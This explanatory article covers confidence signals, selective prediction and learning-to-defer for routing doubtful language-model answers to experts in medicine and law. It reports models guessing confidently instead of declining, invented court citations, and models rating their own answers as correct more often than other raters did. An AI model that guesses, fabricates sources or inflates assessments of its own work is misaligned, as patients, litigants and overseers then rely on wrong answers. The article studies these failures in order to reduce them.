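# Routing Unreliable Language-Model Outputs to Experts in Safety-Critical Settings

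## What does it mean to route an output to an expert?

Routing an output to an expert means estimating how likely a computer system's answer is to be wrong and handing the doubtful cases to an expert better able to deal with them, either a qualified person, such as a pharmacist, or a specialist computer system. The idea began in the 1950s in pattern recognition, the branch of computing that sorts images and other inputs into classes. It has become more important with language models because they write fluently on almost any subject, including subjects where a mistake can injure someone.

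A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Those probabilities describe which words tend to follow which, so a likely sentence can still be false. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) list invented facts, an overly certain tone and answers based on incomplete information as the usual faults in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of how language models decline to answer. Errors can also build up within a single answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so low confidence in the first few can spread and grow through the rest. Montreuil (2026) tries to address this problem in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* by handing single tokens to a larger model.

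Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* gives the customary definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure could kill people, cause heavy financial loss or badly damage the environment. Medical care, aircraft and nuclear power are the traditional examples, and Knight adds emergency telephone services. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched from manual to computer-aided dispatch all at once. The new system worked at first, then almost stopped as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think the delays caused deaths or injuries. Because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, the same language model can be safety-critical when it tells people how many tablets to take and harmless when it writes party invitations. Legal advice qualifies mostly because errors can cause heavy financial loss.

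### The path of one case

Suppose a clinic runs a medication line where patients type in questions about their medicines and a language model drafts the replies. One patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Before the model's draft reaches her, the system attaches a confidence signal, which is a number or label meant to track how likely the draft is to be correct. There are several ways to obtain this signal, and they differ a good deal in quality. The system then compares the signal with a threshold that the clinic has chosen. If the signal is at or above the threshold, the system sends the draft to the patient. Otherwise, it defers the case, which means that the clinic's pharmacist receives the question and writes the reply.

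Routing can also be used with systems other than language models. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a machine at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that read hand-printed forms. The recogniser reached 96% accuracy on digits. It gave each reading a confidence value, and readings below a fixed threshold went to a human transcriber. Garris and Wilson also trained a second neural network to decide which readings to reject, expecting it to beat the threshold, but it did not. They noted that the machine rejected some correct readings and that each rejection reduced the amount of typing saved.

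Wen and colleagues describe much the same workflow for language models, but add two reasons to withhold an answer. The question may be unanswerable as asked, because it is ambiguous or omits a fact the answer depends on. The question or the draft may also conflict with human values such as privacy and safety. Both problems are hard to capture in a confidence signal, so a system that relies only on the threshold can miss them. For example, if the ibuprofen patient never mentions her kidney disease, a draft can look sound and still be wrong for her.

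A model can decide whether to route a question before it drafts an answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to choose between attempting a question and delegating it to a stronger system. Making this choice first avoids drafts that nobody will use. On one set of mathematics problems, the choice took about 151 tokens per question.

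### What deferral is not

Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer a query, which includes anything from a flat "I don't know" to a reply that sets out several views without choosing one. If the system only abstains, the patient with the ibuprofen question has no answer and must ask someone else or guess. Deferral also hands the case to an expert.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three current models, one each from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patient cases, revealing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence in each, for a total of 200 test states. In 137 of these states, at least two models made different choices from the same evidence. A test that offered only "decide" and "abstain" would have recorded asking and deferring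 as the same choice, although asking requires another question to the patient and deferring requires a clinician's time.

Routing also differs from having a human review every output. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* reports that, in the early 2020s, US regulators had approved a handful of machine-learning medical products for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and expected clinicians to oversee every use of the others. It proposes a middle ground, in which the algorithm gives guidance on easy cases and a human expert takes the difficult ones. This saves review time, but most replies then reach patients without a pharmacist reading them first, and the patient's protection on those replies depends on the confidence signal and the threshold.

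Much of the current literature on "routing" has another purpose, which is to reduce computing costs. In an arrangement called a cascade, a small, cheap model answers what it can and a large, expensive one handles the rest. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) presents this as the language-model version of an older problem, deciding when a model should seek help. Both kinds of routing use a signal, a threshold and a second party, but their purposes differ. If computing were free and the large model were better on every kind of question, a cost-saving router would be unnecessary, because every question could go straight to the large model. The medication line would still need its pharmacist, because the large model also makes mistakes. A cascade can serve both purposes, and a safe deployment may well use one, but a reported saving in computing costs is not evidence that fewer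 wrong answers reach patients.

### From the reject option to language models

The founding result comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting inputs, which is to classify an input if its most probable class is probable enough and otherwise reject it. The threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. The paper also derives a general relation between the probability of an error and the probability of a rejection. Chow's analysis assumes that the true probabilities are known, which they rarely are in practice.

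Forty years later El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve when it learns from a limited set of examples. They called the subject selective classification and treated the system as a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that selects which inputs to classify. They were interested in uses where partial service is acceptable or where the error rate must be lower than any ordinary classifier can achieve, and said that such cases often arise in medical diagnosis. The theory does not cover what happens to a rejected input, and a later paper on the subject, *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, gives the output for such an input as "I don't know."

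*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gave the name "learning to defer" to the field, in which a model either makes a prediction or passes the case to an outside decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor. Earlier methods applied the same fixed penalty to every pass, which assumes that the decision-maker is equally good at everything. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's own error on the case in question. In their example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on a form of the cancer that lacks pigment. The older methods would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's doubtful answer. On an illness that the doctor knows well, however, the model should pass more often than its own uncertainty would suggest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*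 (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) later improved the training method and gave content moderation on social networks as a working example, where software removes the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest.

This theory is harder to apply to language models, because their outputs are often not simply right or wrong, as a digit recogniser's are. A paragraph about ibuprofen can be right about the interaction and wrong about the dose, so somebody has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can measure one. Researchers have still applied the theory to language models, often in medicine. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) combines the prescriptions that a language model recommends under successive versions of its instructions, and uses how closely they agree to decide whether to defer. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small specialised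 model reads clinical text and defers some passages to a general language model, which acts as the expert. The specialised model was better overall on one of the two tasks, finding reports of harmful drug reactions, but selective deferral still improved the result, since an expert in this sense only has to be better on the cases it receives.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe any system that answers some cases and defers others. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases. In the notation of El-Yaniv and Wiener, f is the classifier, g(x) is the probability that the system answers input x, and ℓ is the loss, which here equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E for the average over all cases, coverage Φ and risk R are

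Φ = E[g(X)]

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ

where X is the input and Y the true answer. The division by Φ matters, because it makes the answered cases the base of the error rate. Some authors use a different base. Yang and Wu, for example, report a "wrong decision rate" that divides the wrong answers by all cases, answered or not, which gives a lower figure for the same system whenever it defers anything.

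In an example with invented numbers, the medication line receives 1,000 questions a day, and the confidence signal sorts the drafts into three bands. The high band holds 700 drafts, of which 1% are wrong; the middle band holds 200, with 9% wrong; and the low band holds 100, with 25% wrong. That makes 7, 18 and 25 wrong drafts, or 50 in all, so 5% of the clinic's answers would be wrong if it released everything.

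| Bands released | Cases deferred | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, middle and low | 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| High and middle | 100 | 90% | 25 | 2.8% |
| High only | 300 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% |

Deferring the low band sends the pharmacist a tenth of the day's questions and catches half of the day's errors, so one in four of the deferred drafts is wrong. Deferring the middle band as well lowers the error rate among released answers to 1%, but only 18 of the extra 200 drafts are wrong, about one in eleven. To catch the last 7 errors, the pharmacist would have to review the remaining 700 questions, at one error per hundred. This is the risk–coverage trade-off. Lowering the error rate reduces coverage, and catching each further error requires deferring more questions. The trade-off also depends on the signal used to choose which cases to defer. If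 the clinic deferred 100 cases a day at random, it would catch 5 errors on average, and the error rate among the rest would stay at 5%.

A clinic might prefer to start from an acceptable error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the aim as answering as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk at or below a target. El-Yaniv and Wiener use 2% as an illustration. No row of the table gives 2%, but their definition allows g to lie between 0 and 1, so the system may answer a case with some probability. If the medication line released the whole high band and a random half of the middle one, it would send out 800 answers with, on average, 7 + 9 = 16 errors, which is a selective risk of 2% at 80% coverage. Few clinics would want to decide at random whether to answer a patient's question, and a signal with finer gradations would let them avoid it.

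El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a target of zero errors among released answers is attainable under strict conditions: the data must be noise-free, and the list of candidate rules must be finite and include one that is perfectly correct. The system keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all of them agree. If the list is infinite, the guarantee fails in general. Even for classifiers that only draw a straight boundary between two classes, some data distributions force a system that must never err to reject every input. Language models meet none of these strict conditions, so this theory does not support a deployment that promises no errors among its released answers.

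Selective risk also leaves out what happens after deferral. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in businesses, argues that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable. In the clinic, the 25 wrong drafts in the low band become good answers only if the pharmacist gets those questions right. Figures from *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) show how deferral can lower accuracy when the expert is another model. The small model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts. Sending the 10% with the lowest confidence to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B-it, raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, a gain of about eight prompts. Sending half of all the prompts lowered it to 87.7%, because the larger model was right on only 87.5% of the prompts when it worked alone, and at that deferral rate it received many that the small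 model had already got right.

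## Why must a high-stakes deployment know which outputs are unreliable?

A clinic that knows only how often its model is wrong cannot judge whether to trust a particular draft. On the medication line, 5% of all drafts are wrong, but a patient whose question falls in the low-confidence band has a one in four chance of getting a wrong answer. A good confidence signal can place a draft in a smaller group whose error rate is far enough from the average that the clinic would treat that group differently, though it cannot show that the particular draft is wrong.

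The average would matter less if readers could easily recognize wrong answers. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases, describes a model giving a fluent recommendation about a patient whose circumstances were outside its training. The recommendation had the same confidence score as a textbook case, so the reader got no warning from the wording or the score. Lange adds that disagreeing with a fluent system takes real effort on a busy shift, and thinks the system should show its uncertainty instead of leaving clinicians to second-guess it.

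When an error could cause lasting harm, the clinic also has to identify the unreliable draft before sending it, rather than wait for a complaint. It can correct wrong opening hours later, but if the ibuprofen patient has kidney disease and takes the tablets for a week because of a wrong reply, a correction may not restore the kidney function she has lost.

Having the clinic's pharmacist read every draft would use up most of the time that the model saves. At three minutes each, 1,000 drafts a day would take 50 hours to read, while the 100 in the low band would take five.

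These points are reasons to use a signal that separates riskier drafts from safer ones before release. Such a signal helps only if errors are concentrated in drafts that it can be used to identify. If every draft on the medication line had the same 5% chance of being wrong, routing would do no better than deferring at random. The need for a signal also depends on the stakes, since a clinic whose errors were all easy to repair could release every draft and correct mistakes as they came up.

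### Potential harm in medical advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often medical advice from language models could seriously hurt a patient. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Physicians chose promising cases and altered details to keep patients from being identified, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten specialties. Each of these 100 cases also has ten variants, whose changed details should not affect the right advice.

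For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means the doctor should take the action and 3 or less means the doctor should not. Mistakes are more severe the further the rating is from the midpoint, so omitting an action rated 9 or taking one rated 1 could cause severe harm. An error was downgraded from severe to moderate unless all three physicians rated it severe. A grading program built on language models then matched each answer to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

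The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%, with the four clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed, and the rest were harmful recommendations. Recommending nothing would have left the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

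The high share of omissions makes fluent errors harder to catch. A reader can query a dose in the draft more easily than notice a missing test, and a confidence signal that scored only the draft's sentences would also miss the omission. Harmful recommendations can be just as hard to spot. In one of the published cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication beforehand and a slower infusion. Both replies open with a short assessment followed by an orderly list of steps, and only someone who knew the guidance on such reactions could tell that Gemini's was weaker.

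The percentages do not predict how many patients a model would injure. Each case was hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so error rates on routine medication questions could well be lower. The grader was also strict, often scoring an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect an answer to cover. These caveats do less to explain the results on the variants, where every model did worse when irrelevant details changed. A model's score on one description of a problem is therefore not enough to predict how well it will handle the same problem in another patient's words.

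### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model could supply its own warning by declining the questions it cannot answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields that include health and law, measures how often models fail to do so. The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate", although "guessing rate" describes it better:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

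The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions to which a model gave a wrong answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A model may know a great deal and still guess at the rest, so accuracy and willingness to decline do not always go together. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as Artificial Analysis' description implies, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest guessing rates, 8%.

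Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes models' guessing to how most tests award marks. A test that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one always rewards a guess, because a guess with probability p of being right earns p marks on average and declining earns none. If a wrong answer loses a mark, the guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Developers who tune models to do well on the first kind of test will tend to produce models that guess.

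A model with a low guessing rate can still give unsafe answers. The table compares three hypothetical models on 100 questions each, leaving out partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 13% |
| B | 30 | 3 | 67 | 4% | 9% |
| C | 10 | 4 | 86 | 4% | 29% |

Models B and C have almost the same guessing rate, yet model C's answers are wrong about three times as often, because it can answer so few questions correctly that its few guesses make up a large share of its answers. Model A has the highest coverage by far, but none of its 12 wrong answers is flagged. A clinic choosing among these models would need to measure selective risk and coverage as well as the guessing rate, using its own patients' questions.

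Anyone deploying a model in a high-stakes setting would also have to check what a published hallucination rate measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Two such rates are comparable only if they use the same questions and the same denominator.

### Invented citations in court

Outside medicine, the best public record of fluent errors comes from the courts, where anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The landmark example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and filed a document citing at least six decisions that no court had made. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the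 opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court and tribunal decisions of this kind. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses errors that nobody noticed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. In a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the 100 entries also concern people without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers or their firms, though some entries are only suspected uses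 of AI.

Neither collection gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings language models helped to write. Both include invented citations that the people filing them failed to catch. Opposing parties in a lawsuit have a strong incentive to check each other's citations. The medication line lacks this safeguard, because the patient asking about ibuprofen is the only person who reads her reply.

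### Three alternatives to routing

Some people see no need for case-level signals because they expect models to become good enough to answer everything, want a person to review every output, or would keep language models out of high-stakes work. There is evidence for each position.

Recent evidence gives some support to the hope that better models will make routing unnecessary. Robert reports that the number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not regard invented citations as a major problem. The number fell even though legal use of AI seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Models have also become much better at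 avoiding factual errors. When Artificial Analysis introduced its test in November 2025, the best net score was 13 and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a later version of the test, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

However, fewer invented cases do not necessarily mean fewer legal errors. A false description of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which lawyers admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

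Progress has also been uneven. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models did much better than their predecessors, but GPT-5.1 then did significantly worse, with errors in 6.57% of its citations. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so this figure is weak evidence of current quality, but it does show that a newer model can be less reliable at a particular task. Lee, a barrister, expected in February 2025 that better technology would soon end the problem, and now writes that he was wrong.

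Even if the medication line's model improved tenfold, to an error rate of 0.5%, it would still produce five wrong drafts a day, or about 1,800 a year, and the clinic would still need a way to identify them. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate systems can raise the risk from each remaining error, because people come to trust them and stop checking. As the model improved, the clinic could reasonably defer fewer cases to its pharmacist. It could stop deferring once the model did better than the pharmacist on every distinguishable kind of question, since deferral would then make the answers worse. To know when it had reached that point, the clinic would need error rates for each kind of question, not just an overall average.

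Universal review is also attractive because it does not rely on the signal. Lange's example shows that a signal can indicate high confidence in a wrong output, and on the medication line the seven errors in the high band would reach patients unless somebody read those drafts too. A computer can check for some errors cheaply. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web and asked it to check excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted errors. It caught every non-existent case and 84% of the real cases with false descriptions, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Where such a check exists, a deployment should run it on every output. The medication line could look up known drug interactions in the same way, but no database would reveal that a patient had failed to mention her kidney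 disease.

Human review can miss unreliable outputs. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, a 2026 extradition judgment, the High Court in London described how documents from the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, came to cite two non-existent cases. The reviewing lawyer did not check the first document properly before filing it in June 2025. Junior counsel then copied the citations into a second document, and nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. Lawyers on both sides discovered it about eight months after the first filing, in time to keep it from affecting the judgment. The prosecution service said that AI was the likely source but that the critical failing was the lack of checking. Managers checked 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found nothing similar, so the lawyer was apparently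 a competent reviewer who had no reason to treat this document differently from the rest.

Scientific publishing has the same weakness on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them.

Reviewers can also discard good advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the test cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Universal review makes sense when documents are few and very important, as with court filings. Even then, a signal of unreliability would help a reviewer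 decide which parts to read twice. With 1,000 questions a day, the pharmacist would do better to focus on the drafts most likely to be wrong.

Part of the case for keeping language models out of high-stakes work comes from the courts. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court found that freely available tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research", which the Upper Tribunal (2026) later quoted as guidance. In medicine, Managed Healthcare Executive describes a study of 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were usually good at naming the final diagnosis but much weaker at keeping several possible diagnoses open while evidence was still coming in. If a model settles too early on one answer and sounds certain about it, excluding the model is simpler than detecting its mistakes.

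Excluding the model can also cause harm, though. In Wu and colleagues' study, recommending nothing carried more potential for severe harm than following any of the models. That comparison somewhat favours the models, because a patient without AI advice may still see a doctor. The objection to exclusion is stronger the longer that patient would have to wait. On the medication line a pharmacist can answer the same day, so the clinic could exclude the model if it accepted longer waits. Many people who take legal questions to a chatbot have no lawyer, and a ban on AI in law firms would leave them using general chatbots with no expert to check the answers.

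Excluding a task is the right choice when no available signal separates good answers from bad ones, or when nobody can handle the doubtful cases. The exclusion can be narrower than a whole profession. Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbot providers make weaker models decline legal questions beyond their ability, or automatically pass high-stakes ones to a stronger model.

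## How can a system tell that an answer may be wrong?

A confidence signal can come from the probabilities a model computes as it writes, the model's own statement of how sure it is, a comparison with other answers to the same question, or a program trained to recognise errors. The choice depends partly on access to the model. Many commercial models return only text, which rules out signals that use token probabilities or activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to each token). A clinic that runs a model on its own machines can read both, and it can also train the model further.

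| Signal | What the system computes | Access needed | Added cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average or lowest probability among the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model writes about its answer | Text | A few tokens or a short second call |
| Agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | Text | Several full answers |
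| Semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers across different meanings | Text | Several full answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Activation classifier | Chance of a correct answer, estimated from activations | Activations and a set of marked answers | Almost none once trained |
| Second model | Another model's verdict on the answer | Text | At least one call to the other model |
| Confidence token | Probability of a special "confident" token after the answer | Ability to train the model | Almost none once trained |

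### Signals from a single answer

Token probabilities are the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them. However, they measure how likely a particular wording is, and the same advice can be worded in many ways. If the model would write "avoid ibuprofen" and "do not take ibuprofen" with probability 0.45 each, the advice has a probability of 0.9, but either sentence scores only 0.45. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as confusing variation in language with real uncertainty about meaning, and adds that the length of an answer biases the score.

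The system can instead ask the model how sure it is. Wang and Zhang (2026) describe several ways to do this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. The model can write a number after its answer, such as "Confidence: 0.78", or list several candidate answers with a score for each. One version of the list includes "none of the above" and makes the scores sum to 1. The system can also look for phrases such as "I am not very sure", but it then needs a rule that turns each phrase into a number.

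Wang and Zhang warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training, and that it can change with the wording of the request. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' confidence ratings tracked whether they chose to commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer was right. The models were shown their own earlier answers and rated each one on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate step, they chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. A high rating is therefore better evidence that the model will commit to an answer than that the answer is safe to send.

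Stated confidence scores also tend to cluster around a few values. If 800 of the medication line's 1,000 drafts had a stated confidence of 0.9, the clinic could not tell from the scores which of those 800 were riskiest.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A model that picks its tokens with some randomness can answer the same question differently each time. The simplest way to use this variation to check for a possible error is to generate several answers and count how many agree. Agreement is easy to count when the answer is a number or an option on a list, but with free text the system needs some way to recognise when two differently worded answers give the same advice.

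Semantic entropy, introduced in 2023, does this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. A second model, usually smaller, checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true too. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol" entails "avoid ibuprofen", but not the reverse, so these answers go into separate groups.

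The system then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats. Suppose the medication line generates ten answers to the ibuprofen question. Seven tell the patient to avoid the drug, two say that a short course is fine, and one says that it depends on which blood-pressure tablets she takes. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

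H = 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

If all ten answers had the same meaning, the only share would be 1 and the entropy would be 0, since ln 1 = 0. Ten different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

Entropy and simple agreement can rank the same cases differently. If five answers were "avoid" and five were "fine", the entropy would be about 0.69 nats, lower than in the 7–2–1 case, even though the most common answer would have only 50% of the votes instead of 70%. A clinic that plans to send the most common answer might prefer to use that answer's share of the votes rather than entropy.

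Neither measure detects an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers wrongly said that ibuprofen was fine, the entropy would be 0 and agreement would be perfect, just as they would be if all ten were correct.

Repeated sampling also requires a lot of computation. With ten samples per question, the medication line would generate 10,000 answers a day. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions, so grouping could take up to 90 more comparisons per question.

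### Trained signals and second models

A system can also learn to recognise errors from examples. One way is to collect the model's answers to questions with known solutions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the model's activations. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can in principle flag a mistake that the model makes every time, provided that the mistake produces activations similar to those of errors in the training set. On the medication line, pharmacists would have to spend time marking the training answers.

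Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, put the signal into the model itself. In their method, Self-REF, the model first answers a set of training questions. The researchers add a special "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, then train the model on these examples. The training leaves out the content of the wrong answers, so that the model learns when to add the warning without learning to repeat the mistake. For a new answer, the confidence score is

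c = P(confident) / [P(confident) + P(unconfident)]

If the model gives the confident token a probability of 0.6 and the unconfident token 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Chuang and colleagues used this score to decide which questions a small model, Llama 3 8B, should send to the larger Llama 3 70B. On medical exam questions, sending 40% was enough to match the accuracy of the large model working alone. Reaching that accuracy took 80% when they selected questions by the small model's token probabilities after ordinary training, and 100% when they used its stated confidence. These are old models, and the large one got only 62% of the medical questions right, so the experiment is better evidence of how well the token selects cases than of how safe the answers would be today.

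A clinic that can't train its model or read its activations can ask a second model to check the answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared how nine models and ten physicians judged whether short answers to German medical questions were correct. On 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority on 87.8% of answers. An individual physician agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3%.

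However, four of the five models that rated their own answers marked them correct more often than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Most also favoured answers from other models in the same family. The medication line would therefore do better with a checker from a different developer. It should also expect a harder task than the study's, where the physicians who set the standard could see a reference answer.

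### Calibration and ranking

*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026), a study of models that read medical images, describes two models that make the same diagnoses and are wrong equally often. When they are wrong, one reports high confidence and the other reports lower confidence. Only the second model's confidence helps a clinician decide which cases to re-examine.

A signal's ability to score right answers higher than wrong ones is called ranking, or discrimination. Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated signal gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right.

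The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in each bin of the test data.

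The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5.

The clinic's bands show how the two measures can differ. The high band has 693 right drafts and 7 wrong ones, the middle band has 182 right and 18 wrong, and the low band has 75 right and 25 wrong. The table gives the confidence that three hypothetical signals would assign to each band.

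| Signal | High band | Middle band | Low band | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

There are 950 × 50 = 47,500 ways to pair a right draft with a wrong one. Under signal A, the right draft has the higher score in 34,349 pairs, and the scores tie in 10,002. Counting each tie as half gives 39,350, or 83% of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Signal C ranks the drafts in the same order, so it has the same AUROC, but its scores are far too low, with an ECE of 0.7 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.39. Signal B is perfectly calibrated, because 95% of all drafts are right, but it gives every draft the same score and so cannot separate right drafts from wrong ones.

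A threshold's usefulness depends mainly on how well the signal ranks drafts by their likelihood of being correct. With signal C, the clinic could defer every draft scoring below 0.45 and catch the whole low band, but no threshold on signal B could separate that band from the rest. Calibration matters when someone treats the score as the probability that a draft is correct. A rule to release any draft scoring at least 0.9 would give sensible results with signal A but would defer all 1,000 drafts with signal C. The clinic could repair signal C by checking a sample of drafts and replacing each score with the measured accuracy of drafts with that score, but this would not improve signal B.

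In the Self-REF experiments, the best-calibrated signal was often not the best one for routing. When Mistral 7B, another small model, answered general-knowledge questions, the confidence token had the worst calibration of the five signals tested, with an ECE of 0.369, compared with 0.126 for stated confidence. Yet routing by the confidence token matched the large model's performance with only 70% of questions sent to that model, while routing by stated confidence required sending all of them.

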